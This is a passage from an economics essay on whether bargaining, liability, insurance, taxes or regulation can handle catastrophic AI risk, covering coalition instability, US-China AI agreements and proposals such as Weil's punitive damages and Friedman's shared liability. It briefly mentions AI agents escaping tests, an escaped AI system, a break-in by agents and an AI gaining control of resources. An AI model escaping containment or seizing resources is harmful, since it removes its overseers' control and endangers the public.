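Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. The bargain served the carmakers at the expense of people who breathed the exhaust. AI developers who met to discuss safety could likewise agree to take fewer precautions.

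### Why a coalition of all firms may not hold

Even if the law permitted a pact, companies might do better by staying out. *The AI Layoff Trap* studies this incentive for a different externality. In its model, firms save money by replacing workers with AI, but the workers then have less to spend, so every firm in the industry loses sales. Each of *N* firms bears only 1/*N* of the loss its own layoffs cause.

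Let *s* be a firm's saving from automating one task, *ℓ* the sales the whole industry loses as a result, and *k* a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. If *M* firms form a coalition and maximise their joint profit, each of them automates a share of its tasks equal to

(*s* − *Mℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

This example has five firms, with *s* = $60, *ℓ* = $50 and *k* = $100. A firm deciding alone counts only $10 of the $50 loss, so it automates 50% of its tasks. If all five decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate 10%. The table shows how a firm's profit per task, calculated from the model's formulas, would differ from its profit if no firm automated.

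| Firms in the coalition | Share that members automate | Member's profit per task | Outsider's profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −$7.50 |
| Two | 40% | −$7.00 | −$5.50 |
| Three | 30% | −$5.50 | −$1.50 |
| Four | 20% | −$3.00 | +$4.50 |
| Five | 10% | +$0.50 | – |

All five firms would be better off in a full coalition than with no coalition. But a firm that leaves raises its profit from 50 cents to $4.50 per task after the other four adjust. A member of the group of four also gains by leaving. The largest coalition that no member gains by leaving has three firms, and the industry still automates 38% of its tasks on average.

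That calculation assumes that members keep their promises. *The AI Layoff Trap* casts doubt on this, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. Firms also cannot see how much their rivals have automated, and they cannot easily punish a cheat by reversing layoffs that have already happened. New firms make the problem worse. With ten firms instead of five, each firm acting alone would count only $5 of the loss and automate 55%. A successful coalition would raise profits, which tends to attract new firms.

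AI developers are in a similar position if each gains from its own speed while all of them share the danger. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but they cannot easily see how thoroughly a company tests its models, and nobody can take back weights once they are public. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a coalition of every developer would still leave out most of the people at risk, while a coalition of every firm in the model would take account of all the lost sales. Ten developers with 10 million stakeholders each would value the $10 billion safety measure at only $1 billion, so even a pact that held perfectly would not include it.

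### The empty core

The public could join the negotiations and pay developers to stay in a coalition, but a deal among three or more parties can also fall apart because some of them keep getting better offers. Medema illustrates this with an argument that Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen made in 1981. Firms A and B have the right to pollute, and their pollution damages firm C. Profits depend on which firms work together:

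- Alone, A earns $3,000, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000.
- In pairs, A and B earn $15,000, A and C earn $31,000, and B and C earn $36,000.
- All three together earn $40,000.

The three-way deal is the efficient one, but to stop any pair from leaving, it has to give A and B at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These amounts total $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the deal would have to yield at least $41,000, which is $1,000 more than it does.

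The core is the set of deals that no group can improve on by leaving, and here it is empty because some group can always do better. If C pays A $3,000 and B $8,000 to shut down, A can offer B $8,300 to work with A instead. C can then offer B $8,400, and the bidding never has to end. Free negotiation makes this worse because another round costs nothing. If C had the right to clean air, the three-way deal would hold, so the initial entitlement can affect whether bargaining is efficient at all.

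Coase replied in 1981 that the firms would learn from repeated renegotiation and settle on the best deal, or would sign contracts with penalties for leaving. Later work suggests that the problem is fairly unusual. Alex Robson calculated that the theorem still holds in five cases out of six if all possible payoffs are equally likely, though they may not be. Jérôme Magnan de Bornier showed that the example depends on A and B earning more together than apart. If they do, and bargaining is free, they should already have merged, leaving C with only one firm to bargain with.

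AI developers may well earn more together, since two of them could share the cost of training one model. But competition authorities might block the merger that would simplify the bargaining, so Magnan de Bornier's solution is less certain to work for developers.

*Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (2009) compared laboratory bargaining games with and without a core. Inefficient agreements and cycles in the bargaining were more common when the core was empty, especially when property rights were unclear. Rights over AI risk are very unclear, so if developers and the public faced an empty core, they would be bargaining under the conditions that produced the worst results in these experiments.

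### Governments without an outside enforcer

Governments are more promising bargainers than companies. There are few of them, they can tax their citizens instead of waiting for contributions, and they can order their own developers to comply. But no court above them can enforce a deal.

The economist Daron Acemoglu examined this difficulty in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). A political version of the theorem would predict that powerful groups always agree on efficient policies and divide the gains. Acemoglu argued that they often cannot, because whoever controls the state cannot make a binding promise about how they will use that control later. If citizens pay a ruler to give up a harmful policy, the ruler can keep the money and bring the policy back, but if the ruler gives up power first, the citizens can refuse to pay.

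Between countries, the problem is most serious when power is shifting. Suppose two countries could share $100 billion from developing AI carefully, with $20 billion arriving this year and $80 billion later. Either could instead start a race, which would destroy a fifth of the remaining value and give the rest to the winner. A race now would leave $80 billion, and Country A, which is ahead, would have a 60% chance of winning it, for an expected $48 billion. If A waits, Country B will catch up and have a 90% chance of winning a later race. That race would leave $64 billion, so B could expect $57.6 billion from it and would accept no less in a deal. A could then get at most $22.4 billion of the later money. Even if B also gave A the whole $20 billion this year, A would get only $42.4 billion, which is less than the $48 billion it can expect from racing now, so it races.

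Both countries know all these numbers, and a binding promise by B to hand over half of the later money would make both better off. B cannot make that promise, because once it is ahead nobody can force it to pay. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves, even if only some of them could do so.

Countries have carried out agreements without an outside enforcer before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with each side inspecting the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. But inspectors would find it much harder to count copies of a computer program, or judge whether a company had tested it properly, than to count missiles.

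### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, after President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement called it AI.

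In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By November 11, Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military action by itself. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work.

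These agreements could still be useful. A warning about an escaped AI system might prevent a panicked response, and officials who meet regularly may learn what the other side would accept. But the agreements fall well short of a Coasean bargain. Neither government announced a payment, a limit on its developers or a penalty for breaking the deal. Nor did either announce a limit on the speed of development, which the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had proposed for the September talks. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported.

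Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists further matters for the two governments to settle, including open-source models, chip controls and when to bring in other countries. Even choosing whom to send has caused trouble, as at their May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

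### Whether the group is small enough

A defender of Coasean bargaining can still argue that a few leading companies and two governments are few enough to bargain. Groups of four or five oil companies negotiated successfully where larger groups failed, and four governments agreed to pay for a cleaner Rhine. The United States and China have enough at stake to pay for cheap precautions. At $1 million per statistical life, their 1.7 billion people would value the $10 billion safety measure at about $17 billion. The United States alone would value it at $48 billion using the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per statistical life.

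An agreement between the two governments is the strongest case for bargaining over AI risk, because it removes most of the holdouts and free riders. It depends on dangerous systems staying within their reach and on each being able to check what the other's developers are doing. The other 6.3 billion people would have no part in the negotiations, so the two governments could reasonably agree on a level of risk that suited their own citizens but was much too high for everyone else. Each government would also need laws to make its own companies comply.

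## What could stand in for the missing bargain

Laws of that kind would replace bargaining with compulsion, and Coase warned economists not to assume that compulsion works better. He thought doing nothing would often be the right choice, because regulation can cost more than the harm it prevents.

Coase illustrated the danger with a railway whose engines throw sparks onto neighbouring farmland. If the railway owes nothing for the fires, it runs two trains a day, which provide services worth $250 a year, cost $100 to run and burn $120 of crops. If the railway has to pay for the crops, farmers no longer lose money when a field burns, so they plant more beside the line. This would double the damage and make the trains unprofitable, so the railway closes. With the figures he chose, society is $20 a year better off with the trains running and the farmers unpaid than with the railway closed.

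Nobody can expose themselves to more extinction risk in the hope of compensation, so this particular danger hardly arises here. But Coase's general point still holds. The failure of bargaining justifies regulation only if some arrangement people could actually set up would do better than leaving developers alone.

The premise can hold even if the regulator is not very good. Suppose an agency orders developers to install safety measures that cost $10 billion each. Some are worth $80 billion each and the rest are worthless, and the agency cannot tell which are which. Its orders still do more good than harm if more than one in eight measures work. But such an agency might also block useful AI systems, and each such mistake would lose the $20 billion surplus from the earlier example.

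### Ignorant regulators and captured ones

Many critics expect regulators to know too little. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil describes the worry that agencies understand the most advanced systems less well than the companies building them, and that fixed rules cannot keep up. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size. The rule would miss smaller models if new designs made them just as dangerous.

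Other critics expect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to restrain it. In 1971 George Stigler, who had given the Coase theorem its name, argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their benefit. A rule requiring the $10 billion safety measure is worth $10 to each member of the public, while defeating it saves the developer $10 billion. The developer can therefore afford lobbyists, while each citizen would rather leave the lobbying to others. Large developers may also support rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

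Capture is thus partly a milder form of the free-rider problem. It is milder because a few thousand activists can sometimes win a political campaign without raising $10 billion.

These are serious objections, but leaving developers alone has similar faults. A developer knows more than any agency, but even if it served all 10 million of its stakeholders, it would take into account only 1/800 of the deaths. The alternatives to bargaining differ in how much they rely on what the government knows. None of those in the table needs each person's consent or contribution, so they all avoid holdouts and free riding over payment.

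| Arrangement | Who sets the price or limit | Further obstacle it avoids | Obstacle it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts, after some harm | Nobody has to agree on the odds in advance | Developers cannot pay for the largest disasters |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | The developer's own optimism does not set the price | Insurers cannot pay for them either |
| Tax | A legislature or agency | The developer pays before any disaster | Someone must put a price on the risk |
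| Direct rules | A legislature or agency | Safety does not depend on any payment | Someone must judge which risks are acceptable |

### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Ordinary liability fails for the largest disasters because the developer could not pay the damages and, if humanity went extinct, no court would be left to award them. Weil would make developers pay earlier, when a system causes a smaller accident that suggests it could have done much more harm.

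In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would begin with strict liability, which he points out the law already applies to some unusually dangerous activities. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation however careful they were. Courts would then add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to cover the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

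In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000, for an expected harm of $8.1 billion at $1 million per life. If such a system always caused a smaller accident first, a court could add $8.1 billion to the damages for that accident. If only one system in ten did, the court would have to add $81 billion to keep the developer's expected payment the same.

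The proposal therefore depends on how often a smaller accident gives warning. A developer worth $1 trillion could not pay enough if the chance of such an accident were below about 0.8%. Weil's understanding was that insurance policies reach only about $10 billion, and a policy of that size would be enough only if the chance were at least 81%. If a system caused no smaller accident before a catastrophe, its developer would never pay anything.

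Weil would also set higher punitive damages for an accident if the precautions that prevent it would also prevent a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify for higher damages, since the harm was limited but better containment could also stop agents from doing something far worse. An error in a chatbot's legal advice probably would not qualify.

American law currently allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A legislature could change that, but the Constitution also limits the size of the awards. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be lawful. If an accident did $100 million of damage, an $81 billion award would be 810 times as large. Weil's best precedent is TXO v. Alliance (1993), in which the Court let stand a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the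 defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

Juries would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that did not happen, with rival experts advising them. Weil replies that errors matter little if juries overestimate as often as they underestimate, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. He also argues that liability requires less knowledge than regulation, because a court needs to know how large a risk was, while a regulator also needs to know how to reduce it. This is a good reason to prefer liability where warnings are likely, but liability offers little protection if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe.

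### Sharing liability among developers

Friedman proposes a way to raise the limit on what victims could collect. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. A formula would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, using factors such as computing power and AI revenue. American states already make insurers contribute in a similar way when one of them fails.

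In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 trillion expected to lose only $1 billion by skipping a $10 billion precaution against an $800 trillion disaster. If five such developers shared liability, they would together expect to lose $5 billion, still too little to justify spending $10 billion. But they would have a reason to buy a $3 billion precaution that none of them would have bought alone.

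The other four could pay the risky developer to install it, or threaten to stop sharing technology if the developer refused. This would be a Coasean bargain among five parties, about as many as the oil companies that managed to agree. Shared liability could replace an impossible negotiation among billions with one that might succeed. Friedman would add an explicit antitrust exemption so that developers could make such agreements.

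Developers might be careless if their rivals share the bill. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer that caused the harm spend everything it has before the others pay anything. He adds that developers can already leave the public with whatever they cannot pay, so his scheme would at least move that cost to companies able to watch one another. A weakness of the formula is that it relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size, and a large developer may be more careful than a small one.

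The American nuclear industry offers some evidence. Operators must buy private insurance, and all of them owe further premiums if an accident at one operator's plant costs more than its policy covers. A blog post by aashishreddy says that operators created a body to police one another's safety partly because they realised they might have to pay for others' negligence. But the scheme covers only about $16 billion per accident, and federal law caps operators' liability at that amount.

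### What insurers will cover

Car insurance shows how a requirement to insure can improve safety. Nearly every US state makes car owners carry insurance for harm to others. According to AI Frontiers, insurers fund an institute that rates car safety because they lose money if the ratings are wrong. If AI developers had to buy liability insurance, insurers would have to estimate the danger with their own money at stake, and a developer that thought its system harmless would still have to persuade one of them.

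However, an insurer charges only for claims it expects to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. An insurer would also charge nothing for the chance of extinction, since nobody would be left to claim. Compulsory insurance can reduce that risk only if precautions against smaller disasters also prevent extinction.

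In 2026 insurers seemed reluctant to cover even ordinary AI risks. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) found in May that the largest AI companies were struggling to buy as much cover as they wanted. Insurers had little data to predict losses with, and most of the new AI-specific policies were narrow. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), more insurers were asking state regulators to approve standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Nobody yet knew how many would use the clauses, and a lawyer who handles insurance disputes thought some would charge extra for the risk instead.

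In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a major AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance had not fully covered the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The $800 trillion disaster would cost more than 500,000 times as much as the settlement.

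Catastrophe bonds could draw on investors' money as well as insurers'. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them a high annual return. If a defined disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that developers with better safety ratings should pay investors less. Either a court judgment or a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, could trigger the payout. A court judgment would be more accurate but slower.

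AI Frontiers estimates that investors in the bonds would want 10% to 14% a year to accept an expected annual loss of 2%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would hold $350 million to $500 million, or at most about six cents for each person alive. It might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The bonds would also do little to encourage expensive precautions. A developer that pays $10 million a year can save at most that much each year by becoming safer, so it would not install a $10 billion measure to get a better rating.

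Other proposals would enlarge the pool. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that developers jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining private insurance and an industry pool with a federal backstop. The backstop would help victims but leave taxpayers with the largest losses.

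Insurers could still help the government set a tax or write a rule by estimating the cost of severe AI risks. The US government already makes them estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI.

### Taxing the risk

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity imposes on others. Leaving out the $10 billion safety measure costs the public $80 billion, so the tax would be $80 billion and the developer would install the measure. The figure need not be exact, because any tax above $10 billion would have the same effect. But if the government thought the measure cut the risk by only 1 in a million, it would set the tax at $8 billion, and the developer would pay it rather than install the measure.

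The government also has to decide what to tax. Weil observes that every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in danger. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme that would work much like a tax, with a fee for each training run based on its effective computing power. Computing power would be fairly easy to measure, but a fee based on it alone would not reward developers for installing safety measures.

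Disagreement about the odds would make the tax rate very hard to set. If an existential catastrophe killed everyone and each life were valued at $1 million, the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% chance of one by 2100 would justify charges of $9.6 trillion in total. The concerned group's 20% would justify $1.6 quadrillion, about 14 times the world's annual output. No developer could pay its share of the larger sum, so the tax would amount to a ban.

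Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference, look for a charge that works despite uncertainty and disagreement. In their model, a regulator setting an ordinary Pigouvian tax has to know how much society values a better outcome, what conditions to expect, and how costs and benefits vary between firms. They replace the tax with payments between firms. Each firm receives

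(*a* − *A*) × *p*,

where *a* is how much the firm does of some useful activity, such as safety work, *A* is the average across all firms, and *p* is a price that depends on how things turn out. Suppose the average is 10 units, and the price turns out to be $1 billion. A firm that does 12 units receives $2 billion, and one that does 8 pays $2 billion. The payments always add up to zero.

The regulator announces in advance how the price will depend on the outcome. In the main version of the model, a worse outcome means a higher price. A firm that expects a bad outcome therefore does more safety work, without having to reveal what it knows or persuade anyone else. Andrei and Garlappi prove that this produces the best result achievable while firms keep their information private. Disagreement doesn't block this arrangement, though it would block a bargain over the price of a risk.

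The proof assumes a very large number of tiny firms. With only three developers, each one's extra work would raise the average, so it would collect only two-thirds of the price for each extra unit. A regulator might correct for that by raising the price. A harder problem is that the price depends on an outcome that everyone can observe afterwards. After extinction nobody would pay anyone, so even a developer that expected extinction would have no reward to work for. The paper's own AI example concerns firms that overinvest in AI to take one another's customers, and the method looks much more promising for that kind of harm.

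Payments could instead depend on warning signs, such as how often AI agents escape from tests. But developers would often be the first to know about an escape, and a developer facing a large payment would have a reason not to report it.

### Licences, standards and bans

Direct rules can stop a developer before it does harm, so they do not depend on what it could pay afterwards. A safety standard sets the precautions developers must take. Licensing requires them to get permission before they train or release a system, and a prohibition bars all of them from doing so. The statutes in force in late 2026 relied more on plans, tests and reports.

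The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 when a limit works better than a tax. A government that misjudges a developer's costs will set either a tax that allows too much risk or a limit that is needlessly expensive. If harm rises steeply once an activity passes a certain point, too much risk is the worse mistake, and a limit is safer. Catastrophic AI risk may well follow this pattern, although nobody knows where that point is.

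A standard requires the most technical knowledge, because the government has to say which precautions work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would delegate that work by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient. Private auditors may be better informed than an agency, but developers could capture them too.

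Weil would prefer a licence that depends on insurance. The regulator would estimate the most harm a system could do, and the developer could release the system after buying that much cover. An insurer with money at risk would therefore make the final judgement. But if the regulator estimated the harm at $800 trillion, no insurer would sell the policy, and the requirement would effectively ban the system.

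A ban requires the government to know that a system is too dangerous, but not how to make it safe. Weil thinks a ban is also the only policy that could prevent a disaster from a system everyone reasonably believed was safe. He doubts that the United States would pass one or that anyone could enforce it worldwide. A mistaken ban could also do great harm, particularly if AI would have reduced deaths from disease. Banning only a narrow class of systems, and lifting the ban once developers had met a stated test, would limit that harm.

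### Government as the public's agent

In each of these arrangements, a government does some of what the public would have done in a bargain. A defender of Coase could describe the government as an agent that negotiates with developers for its citizens. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each public expense together with the taxes to pay for it, and that approval require near unanimity, so that taxation would resemble a voluntary purchase.

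Most governments act without near unanimity. They solve free riding by taxing people who would rather not pay, and holdouts by letting a majority overrule a minority. Coase called government a "super-firm" because it can seize property and give orders where an ordinary firm has to make a deal. The United States could buy the $10 billion safety measure for about $29 per resident, and residents who objected would still have to pay. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, the measure would be worth $142 to each resident.

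This compulsion makes the purchase possible, but it removes the evidence that a voluntary deal provides. When two neighbours agree on a price, each shows that they prefer the deal to no deal. A tax or a rule shows only that officials or a majority wanted it, so citizens must judge separately whether their government chose well and whether developers influenced the choice. Elections let citizens replace a government that serves them badly, but usually only after the decision has been made, and voters must weigh many other issues at the same time.

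Foreigners cannot replace the missing bargain. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and again cuts the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 100,000. Americans would value it at about $48 billion, so a government that served them perfectly would neither buy the measure nor require American developers to install it. Even at only $1 million per statistical life, the rest of the world would value it at another $77 billion, bringing the total to about $125 billion, more than the measure costs. Most of those people live in countries with no leading AI developer to tax or regulate, so their governments could influence the decision only by paying or threatening the United States or signing a treaty with it.

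People not yet born have no government to do even that. Living voters can choose to protect them, as some parents and altruists would, and pass part of the cost on to them as public debt. But if voters care only about their own lives, a government that represents them faithfully will give no weight to the interests of later generations.
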